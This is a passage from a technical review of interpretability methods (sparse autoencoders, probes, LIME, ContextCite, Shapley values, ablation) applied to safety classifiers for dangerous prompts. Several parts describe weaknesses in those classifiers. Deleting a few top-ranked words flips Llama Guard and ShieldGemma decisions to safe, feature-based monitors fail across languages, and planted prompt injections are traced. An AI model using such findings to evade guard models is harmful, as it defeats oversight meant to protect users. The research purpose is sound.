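SAE features are also easier to name. Researchers typically show a language model some texts on which a feature is active and ask for a short description, but these descriptions can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that identified items related to Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but whose automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

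### How the candidates change with the seed

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs for Llama 3 8B on the same data with different seeds and found that two runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). Lim and colleagues add that the overlap was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for equally sparse TopK SAEs, and that it grew with longer training.

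Several later studies count two features as the same if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, since random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but it still allows directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

By this standard, Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap. They trained 96 SAEs for GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds, and a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. If a probe selected nine features at random, about seven would have a match in another SAE at this rate, compared with fewer than three at the rate Paulo and Belrose found.

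Stability selection does not detect this instability, because it resamples the labelled cases but keeps the same dictionary. A feature can therefore have a selection frequency of 1 and still have no counterpart in another dictionary. Testing for this requires training several dictionaries, fitting the probe on each, and checking whether the selected features match.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are not simply noise. Their individual directions change from one SAE run to the next, but together they span much the same lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space.

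The choice of SAE can change a sparse fit even when the dictionary loses no information. Suppose a label depends on one direction in a three-dimensional subspace, and the first SAE has a feature for exactly that direction. A second SAE represents the same subspace with three perpendicular features, each with a cosine of 0.58 to the original direction, so none counts as a match. If we ignore the encoder's cut-off at zero, a probe needs one feature with a coefficient of 1 in the first SAE, but three with coefficients of 0.58 in the second. The L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.73 for the same predictions, so the lasso is more likely to shrink the three features' coefficients or replace the features with others.

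For most purposes, losing an unstable feature matters less than losing a stable one. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Removing unstable features did much less damage, even though they removed four times as many to allow for these features' lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

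Lim and colleagues found that SAE features in crowded regions, where many decoder directions are similar, were more stable than other features. They had expected the opposite, because an SAE has more ways to divide a crowded region. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. This measure alone predicted whether a feature would reappear in two other runs with an AUROC of 0.816. How often a feature was active predicted stability much less well, with an AUROC of 0.610.

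A crowded feature might seem stable only because some other direction is always nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activations. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest feature in the other SAE was not. Crowding can therefore be used to flag doubtful candidates from a single training run. But all the runs saw the data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match. Stability also depended heavily on the number of active features (k), with about 64 per cent of features stable at k = 64 but only 3 per cent at k = 256.

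The most important features can be the least stable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's text prediction worsened when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. This is consistent with the finding that unstable features matter little on average, because the reversal involves only about 1 per cent of features. But those features are at the top of the ranking, where instability is the biggest problem for anyone who starts reading there.

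Delisle and Tan traced the problem to a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, as long as their other components cancel out. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so it doesn't favour any one combination. An L1 penalty favours features that point closely along the direction, because a feature that points only partly that way needs a larger activation to make the same contribution. When they added such a penalty, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

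The two Gemma models tested did not have this problem. The importance score also measures the effect on text prediction in general, so it doesn't show that a probe for harmful prompts would select the affected features.

Good probe accuracy is no evidence that the candidates are stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 5 million to 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Probes that used a single SAE feature were about as accurate with 5 million tokens as with 500 million. But in one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those of the largest run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

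### Splitting and absorption

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary may divide concepts in a way that makes the lasso's ranking misleading. In feature splitting, an SAE represents one concept with several narrower features, such as separate ones for guns, knives and explosives instead of one for weapons. This spreads the concept's correlation with the label across them.

Suppose the features are standardised, half the prompts in a dataset are dangerous, and one feature is on for exactly those prompts. Its correlation with the label is 1, so it enters the lasso first. Then suppose the SAE splits it into ten features, each on for a different tenth of the dangerous prompts. Together they still determine the label perfectly, but each has a correlation of only 0.23 with it. A feature for long prompts with a correlation of 0.3 would enter before any of them. The concept now ranks lower because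 the SAE divides it more finely, even though the language model is the same.

Absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. If the direction for explosives already includes a component for danger, the SAE can represent a request about explosives with that feature alone. Training for sparsity encourages this because it saves one active feature. The danger feature is then off for those requests, even though the model still represents them as dangerous. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature therefore doesn't mean the information is absent.

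Suppose again that half the prompts are dangerous and that a fifth of those are about explosives. Without absorption, the danger feature alone predicts the label perfectly. With absorption, the danger feature is on for only 40 per cent of all prompts, and the explosives feature is on for the 10 per cent that are about explosives. If the features and the label are standardised, the danger feature enters the lasso at λ = 0.82 and the explosives feature only at λ = 0.44. Between those values, the probe uses only the danger feature, which is off for every request about explosives, so the probe gives those requests the same score as harmless prompts.

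At a lower λ, the probe catches requests about explosives, but the ranking is easy to misread. The explosives feature looks like a separate cause of the label, when it is on the list only because it stands in for danger in general. If the training prompts included no requests about explosives, the feature would get a coefficient of zero at every λ. The probe would then seem to have found a general sign of danger but would miss the first request about explosives.

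Training the SAE on more data may not reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption did not consistently fall as the data increased, and that SAEs trained on less data often had less of it.

### Probes on SAE features and on raw activations

If SAE features were close to the concepts a model uses, probes on them should do well, especially with little data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they fitted an L1 logistic regression to only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, which excluded most of the dictionary before the regression was fitted. They compared these probes with five types of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

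The SAE probes did better on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. A method that does worse on average can still be useful for some tasks, so the researchers also tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helped. They chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, then measured its performance on test data. They chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding the probes slightly lowered average performance. The probes also gave no overall advantage with few examples, very uneven classes or wrong labels.

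On eight datasets where the test cases differed from the training cases, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A monitor for dangerous requests built from such features could fail in the same way when a user switches languages.

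These results depend on the baseline. In a further test on 60 of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes each feature's largest value over all the tokens, which raised the probes' success rate to 19.6 per cent. That rate fell to 8.7 per cent when the probes on raw activations could also use all the tokens.

In a language model, nobody knows the true features, so a poor result could mean either that the SAE failed or that the model has no such features to find. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Some features tended to occur together, and others could be active only when a more general feature was. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 features and tested how well each SAE feature detected the true feature closest to it.

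The best type of SAE had an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression on the raw activations. SAEs therefore miss part of the structure even when the activations are sums of separate directions. Logistic regression had the advantage of labels for each true feature, which the SAEs lacked. The comparison also tests SAE features one at a time, so a sparse probe that combined several might close some of the gap.

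### What readable features add

The better argument for SAE features is that people can read the resulting list. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to users at the expense of the truth. They trained a linear probe on SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and 9B to tell sycophantic answers from others. Most of the probe's weights were close to zero, and a few were far larger than the rest. A probe on raw activations had no such outliers, so it wasn't obvious which weights to examine first.

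The researchers found this pattern by training the probe briefly on all the features and keeping those with the largest weights, not by using an L1 penalty. The weights barely changed when they trained the probe on different combinations of layers, but every run used the same SAEs, so this doesn't test whether the outliers would reappear in SAEs trained with a new seed. It is also unclear how using more readable features affected accuracy, because the paper reports 93 to 100 per cent for the SAE probe against 100 per cent for the raw probe in one passage, and 80 against 60 per cent in another.

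Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used L1 logistic regression. They wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions a teacher or reviewer could check. They had a language model describe each SAE feature, then tested whether a model could use the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new texts. They kept only features whose predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of at least 0.7, and fitted the regression to those. For any text, the detector can then list the features that contributed most to its score, with their descriptions.

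One version is built from a Gemma model fine-tuned to detect AI text, and another from the original Gemma model. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The first column gives scores on texts like those in training, and the other two give scores on texts from different sources.

| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
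| SAE features of the fine-tuned model | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| SAE features of the original model | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Linguistic features, such as parts of speech | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

On the COLING test set, Dugan and colleagues' detector, which used SAE features of the original model, did far better than the fine-tuned model. This seems to conflict with the poor results Kantamneni and colleagues found on unfamiliar data, but the two studies used different baselines. Dugan and colleagues did not compare their detector with a linear probe on the original model's raw activations, so the gain may come from leaving the model unchanged rather than from the SAE.

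SAE features of the fine-tuned model come closer to explaining that model's decisions, and they fail on the same test set. Features of the original model make a separate detector, which is more reliable on new sources but doesn't explain why the fine-tuned model flagged a particular essay.

A readable list can also expose a flaw in the data. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the features that best separated human from AI-written text, one of them responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also have revealed this, if they had checked which tokens in other texts it scored highest, but the SAE feature made the flaw easier to notice.

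### Whether neurons need replacing

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly wrong. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

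On this account, many neurons that seem to mix several concepts detect one concept that has grown by small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one function.

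If he is right about the poles, the measure used in the hallucination studies is a poor choice because it ignores the sign of the activation. A neuron with one job at each pole would look like a neuron with two jobs. Treating the two poles as separate candidates would solve this but double the number of candidates.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, reports a related but narrower finding about what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still do different things in different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

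That neuron's output has a single meaning, but it would still be hard to interpret with a probe, because a probe gives each neuron one weight for all contexts. If the training prompts included questions about password cracking but none about the Bible, the neuron could look like a sign of danger, and the probe would then give a higher danger score to a question about the Gospels.

Evidence on whether neurons are as sparse as SAE features is mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also describes neurons as sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study, points out that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from one model. The study measured how many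 neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction loss within 2.9 per cent of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even the lower share is far above the 0.4 per cent of features active in the GPT-2 SAEs, although the two figures measure different things.

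Neurons can also work as named detectors without labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by reading what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Rankings of neurons are easier to compare than rankings of SAE features because neurons belong to the model itself. Two research groups that study the same model can compare their lists of neurons directly, although a list can still change from one resample to the next, as Cavus and colleagues found. If each group trained its own SAE, they would first have to work out which features correspond, and some would have no counterpart.

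## Ranking the inputs: sparse surrogates and attribution scores

Sparse regression can also rank the words of a single prompt to explain one decision. An analyst alters the prompt many times, records the classifier's output for each version, and fits a sparse model to the results. This model is called a surrogate because it approximates the classifier near that prompt. The analyst controls which words appear together in the altered prompts, whereas someone fitting a probe has to accept whatever correlations exist between the network's neurons.

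### How LIME ranks the words of one text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For a text classifier, it works as follows:

1. Describe the text by a list of ones, one for each word.
2. Make many shortened copies. For each copy, draw at random how many words to keep and which ones, and set the entries for the other words to zero.
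3. Run the classifier on each copy z and record f(z), the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Follow the lasso path until it has selected K words, then refit those words by weighted least squares.

The refit minimises the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies, where g(z) is a weighted sum of the words that remain. It also removes the lasso's shrinkage. The words are then ranked by their coefficients.

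Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" came from the message headers and appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of which were in the "Atheism" class. The ranking was useful because it showed which words the classifier relied on, whether or not they were related to religion.

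### What random deletion fixes

If "bomb" and "detonator" always occur together in the training prompts, they are exact duplicates for any regression on those prompts. But an analyst explaining a classifier's decision on one prompt can delete "bomb" from some copies of it and "detonator" from others. If each word is kept with probability one half, independently of the rest, the words are uncorrelated apart from chance. No word can then act as a near-duplicate or a decoy, and the sum in the irrepresentable condition is zero.

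LIME's own sampling does not quite achieve this. It first draws the number of words to keep, so copies with many words removed tend to lack both words of any pair. This gives every pair a correlation of about 0.3 before weighting. Equal positive correlations still satisfy the irrepresentable condition, and giving more weight to copies with few words removed generally lowers the correlations.

The coefficients also have a causal meaning that a probe's weights lack, because each one estimates how much removing a word changes this classifier's output. The estimate is local, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature that matters for one text may not matter in general.

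Sampling noise can still reorder words with similar effects, as in the toy experiment in *S-LIME*. More data does remedy this here, because the true correlations are zero or mild, and collecting it only requires more runs of the classifier.

Deletion also produces texts that nobody would write. A guard model, which screens prompts or answers for harm, may never have been trained on strings such as "how I a at home", so its score may reflect the broken grammar more than the missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training covered the altered inputs. Few classifiers meet the second requirement when words are deleted at random.

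Interaction between words is the other remaining problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the original text.

### Which passages led to an answer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the same idea to find which parts of a supplied document led a language model to write a given statement. They split the document into sources, usually sentences, and make shortened versions by keeping each source with probability one half. For each version, they compute the log-odds that the model would write the original statement. They then fit a lasso to these log-odds and use its coefficients as the sources' scores.

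The conversion matters because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, while a weighted sum can take any value. The analyst sees the model's own probability, not just a yes-or-no label, and so can convert it by inverting the link function. An analyst fitting a probe to labels would have to infer that function.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 shortened versions of a 98-sentence document, while removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs. With so few versions, more than a dozen of the 4,753 pairs of sentences would be correlated by chance at 0.5 or more in absolute value. The lasso still works because usually only a few sentences matter (two in this example) and their effects on the log-odds nearly added up. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the method to single tokens, with a fixed penalty level of 0.01.

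Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the top-ranked sources and measuring how far the statement's log-probability fell. Across three datasets and two models, 32 versions were enough for the scores to match or beat rankings based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning or removing one source at a time. Attention weights came close for Llama 3 8B but did poorly for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model.

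They also planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer (prompt injection), and the method ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time. This is an easy case for a sparse fit because one source has a very large effect. More recent work, such as *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), studies how many model calls are enough to approximate the effect of removing each source on its own.

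### Gradients and Shapley values

Other attribution methods score features without fitting a surrogate. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, and let b be a baseline input that represents the absence of content, such as a prompt with every word blanked out.

Gradient times input multiplies a feature's value by the slope of the score at x:

x_j · ∂f(x)/∂x_j

Some researchers replace x_j with x_j − b_j, which is the same if the baseline is zero.

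Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

(x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, so for text one computes these products for each number and adds them up.

Shapley values need no slopes. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, the value of feature j is

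φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that exclude j. This is the average change in the score when feature j joins, over every order in which the features could be added. The number of sets doubles with each extra word, so software such as SHAP usually approximates the sum.

### Two words that matter only together

Suppose a classifier flags a prompt as harmful only if it contains both "build" and "bomb". Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the words are present and 0 if they are absent. The score is then x₁x₂, and the baseline is a prompt with neither word. A second classifier flags the prompt if it contains either word, so its score is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Both flag a prompt that contains both words. Each method gives the two words equal scores:

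| Method | Score per word if both are needed | Score per word if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one word | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear fit, each word kept half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear fit, each word kept 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Three of the methods give the same results under both rules, and so does the lasso. If each word is kept half the time and the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the L1 norm, both words enter the model at λ = 0.125 and have coefficients of 0.5 − 4λ under either rule. But deleting "bomb" would clear the prompt under only one of the rules.

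The first two methods have the reverse weakness: they give both words a score of zero when either word is enough. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for toxic text, where several reasons can each be important but redundant together, so adding up their importance scores makes little sense.

Interactions can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third word adds 0.7 on its own, so the score is x₁x₂ + 0.7x₃. Removing one word at a time ranks the first two words highest, with effects of 1 each against 0.7 for the third. Shapley values rank the third word highest, with 0.7 against 0.5 for each of the others. A linear fit gives the same ranking as Shapley values if the analyst keeps half the words, but the same ranking as one-at-a-time removal if the analyst keeps 90 per cent. These numbers are all correct because each method measures the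 effect of a different change.

Another problem with gradients is that they depend on how the network behaves between possible prompts. A network that outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = 20(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), gives almost exactly the same output as x₁x₂ on every possible prompt. But its curve is nearly flat when both words are present, so gradient times input falls from 1 for x₁x₂ to about 0.0009, while integrated gradients stays at about 0.5. This network's log-odds are exactly linear in x₁ and x₂, so an unpenalised linear fit after ContextCite's conversion to log-odds would give each word a coefficient of 20 and leave no interaction.

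### Finding the interactions

A surrogate can distinguish the two rules if it includes the product of the two word variables as a candidate feature. These variables, s₁ and s₂, equal 1 when the corresponding word is present and −1 when it is absent. The score is (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)/4 if both words are needed and (3 + s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂)/4 if either is enough. The single-word coefficients are identical, and the sign of the product's coefficient shows which rule applies. When each word is kept half the time, all such products are uncorrelated with one another, which suits a sparse fit.

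A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and about 75 million sets of five, too many to check each one for an interaction. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the few large interactions without listing every set. It uses an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, to choose which words to delete, and then decodes the classifier's outputs to identify the interactions. In the paper's running example, a film review contains the words "never fails to impress". When words are scored singly, "never" and "fails" each appear to make the review positive, while SPEX identifies the pair.

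SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 words and interactions of up to five words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by fitting boosted decision trees to the results of random deletions and reading the interactions off the trees. Trees build up interactions one word at a time, which works if the smaller parts of an important interaction also matter. On two tasks, more than 80 per cent of the parts formed by dropping one member from an important interaction were also among the largest terms. An exclusive-or rule has no such smaller parts, so the trees could miss it.

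On film reviews, question answering and image captions, the method predicted the outputs for new deletions about 15 to 25 per cent better than the lasso. The lasso stopped improving as the number of deletions grew, as we would expect if its remaining error came from interactions rather than noise. None of these tasks involved a safety classifier, but a rule that flags a dangerous subject only when it appears with a request for instructions would also depend on an interaction.

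### Attribution scores for a linear probe

If the score is a weighted sum, β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, the differences between the methods disappear. The slope with respect to feature j is β_j everywhere, so averaging it along a path changes nothing. Adding feature j to any set of features changes the score by the same amount. Gradient times input (measured from the baseline), integrated gradients and Shapley values with absent features set to their means therefore all equal

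β_j(x_j − b_j)

where b_j is the mean of feature j. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran into this identity with a linear probe on SAE features, and had to add a small neural network as a second probe before they could compare the methods at all. The identity holds for the log-odds of a logistic probe, but not for its probability, which is a curved function of them.

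These scores describe a probe's output exactly, but any weakness in its weights carries over to them. Suppose two near-duplicate neurons are both 3 units above their means. A sparse fit to one resample may give them weights of 2 and 0, and a fit to the next may give 0 and 2, with almost the same predictions. Their attribution scores then change from 6 and 0 to 0 and 6. An elastic net might give each neuron a score of 3. We therefore cannot determine which neuron the network uses by computing Shapley values after a sparse fit.

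Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general version of this. If equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and decide between every pair of features. The lasso can give all the weight to one of the features and none to the other, an imbalance they describe as infinite. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 trained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features, much as cluster stability selection accepts groups.

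The theorem matters for probes, which researchers routinely refit. It matters less for LIME on a deployed guard model, because the model is fixed and the analyst controls the correlations among the words.

### How much the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares attribution methods on the same predictions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes the 2022 paper's measures, which include the share of top-ranked features that two methods have in common, the share with the same rank or sign, and the correlation between the full rankings. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable.

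*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also argues that disagreement between methods reveals a fault only if they use the same baseline, way of removing features and definition of the score. The three-word example supports this, since the rankings differ even though every calculation is exact. A method that gives different rankings on repeated runs with the same settings is unstable.

Attribution methods show similar disagreement on safety classifiers. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared word rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. The closest methods, attention and gradient times input, reached about 0.45, meaning they ordered nearly three pairs in four the same way. LIME's agreement with the others was close to zero or negative.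 Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to LIME scoring whole words while the others score fragments of words. They also ran LIME with only 128 deletions per text, so sampling noise may have contributed.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) examines a toxicity classifier trained on comments from news sites. SHAP put most of the weight on a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread it over the surrounding text. The paper uses selected examples, so it shows that the two methods can give quite different explanations, but not how often they do.

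### What an attribution score cannot settle

Shapley values and integrated gradients have two properties that many researchers regard as strengths. They are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. They are also linear, which here means that if the model sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

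Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores with both properties can fail to reveal how the model behaves near an input. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. The worst-case rates of correct answers for the two possibilities, taken over all the models a moderately flexible network could represent, add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin flip achieves.

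A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the danger score is 0.1 when a neuron is at its baseline of 0 and 0.6 when it is at its observed value of 1. Completeness requires the neuron's attribution to be 0.5. But at 1 the score could still be rising, or it could have already peaked and be falling. The attribution is the same in both cases, although a small increase in the neuron would raise the danger score in the first and lower it in the second.

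(Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, because Shapley values and integrated gradients have both.)

The theorem does not apply to linear models, and the plain gradient does measure the effect of very small changes. The theorem also assumes that features take a continuous range of values, so it applies more directly to neurons than to words, which are either present or absent. But the two-word example shows a similar failure for words, because a Shapley value of 0.5 is compatible with deletion having the full effect or none.

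The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. They used the scores to predict which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both tasks. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change to study, then running the model on many changed inputs. For a guard model, that can be as simple as deleting the phrase and checking whether the decision flips.

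### Tests on moderation and guard models

Several recent studies compare attribution scores with a list of words that should matter. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained classifiers to detect unsafe prompts and applied LIME and SHAP to the classifiers. They also trained a model to mark the unsafe words directly. The table gives F1 scores (%) for the larger version of each model, tested on the dataset it was trained on.

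| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Model trained to mark words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 31.7 | 45.9 | 79.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 33.4 | 39.9 | 75.8 |
| ToxicChat | 17.7 | 21.5 | 66.0 |

The gap is weak evidence about faithfulness because GPT-4o-mini chose the words counted as correct, and the third model learned from labels of the same kind. LIME and SHAP may have done badly because the classifiers relied on other words, which an auditor would want to know. Islam and Surdeanu tested whether masking the marked words changed decisions, and on AEGIS2.0 masking the top three lowered the detection score from 87.8 to 37.8. But they ran this test only for their own model and didn't mask random words for comparison.

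Results also vary with the model and the reference used for comparison. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that SHAP scored 69 per cent for one multilingual model when compared with the words people had marked in Portuguese posts.

The method that agrees best with people can differ from the one whose top-ranked words most affect the classifier. On English posts, Qureshi and colleagues found that attention best matched the words people had marked, but removing the words ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered the classifier's confidence most, by 0.72, compared with 0.64 for attention and 0.25 for LIME. On posts that mixed Hindi and English, removing the top words chosen by gradient times input had the largest effect. They trained a separate classifier with each method to bring its explanations closer to the human ones,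 so these differences may come partly from the classifiers.

Removal tests can also miss faults. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines attribution methods that favour certain words or positions regardless of the task. Two standard measures track how the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed or when only those words are kept. In the paper, neither measure revealed the most biased method when the model had failed to learn its task.

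Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) ran the most informative test on deployed guard models in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*. They trained a model to find the user's words that steer a long conversation towards an unsafe answer, then deleted its top-ranked words, up to 15 per cent of the user's text, from conversations that a guard model had flagged. This changed 50.6 per cent of the decisions by Meta's Llama Guard from unsafe to safe, compared with 17.7 per cent for random words. For Google's ShieldGemma, the figures were 28.7 and 15.2 per cent. Deleting words from a list of suspicious vocabulary changed about 7 per cent of each model's decisions, fewer than deleting random words did.

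On a smaller set of conversations, Subramanian and colleagues compared how well different methods ranked the user's messages. Their model had an average precision of 91.5 per cent, against 83.1 for gradient times input and 76.0 for integrated gradients. But their model had the advantage of learning from experiments in which the researchers replaced parts of a conversation and replayed the rest, while the gradient methods had no such training. The comparison therefore mainly shows the value of data from interventions.

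Subramanian and colleagues also trained a version of their model that could not relate one message to another. It detected unsafe conversations slightly better than the full model, with an average precision of 97.5 per cent against 94.5. But deleting its top-ranked words reversed only 17.0 per cent of its decisions, compared with 48.4 per cent for the full model.

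## Whether highly ranked internal features change the decision

Deleting a word from a prompt and rerunning the classifier shows whether its decision depends on that word. Researchers can test a neuron or an SAE feature similarly, by changing it while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Three studies from September and October 2026 did this with features that a probe had ranked highly. In each, the probe's ranking gave some information about which features affect the output, but much less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

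### Ablation and steering

A feature with activation a adds a·d to the model's activations h, where d is the neuron's outgoing weights or the SAE feature's decoder direction. To give the feature a new value v, one replaces h with

h + (v − a)·d

and lets the later layers run as usual. Ablation sets v to zero or to the feature's average value. Steering adds a chosen amount to the feature, so that v = a + α.

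For a true-or-false question, researchers measure either how many answers flip or how far the margin moves. The margin is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", where a logit is the model's score for a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. An edit that lowers every margin by 2 flips only the "True" answers whose margins were below 2. A feature can therefore shift every margin but reverse very few decisions, and the flip rate depends partly on how many borderline cases the dataset contains.

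The choice of v matters more than it seems to. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the claimed fact, and describe each edit to a feature by a dose. A dose of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the other statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −3, which puts it three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. On the false statement, the same edit is a dose of +3, which strengthens the existing signal of falsehood. Zeroing the neuron therefore sends the later layers a signal of falsehood for both statements. Setting it to its average of 3 would remove the difference between them. But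 even that edit can be a large dose for a pair whose two values are close together and far from 3.

### Choosing a random control

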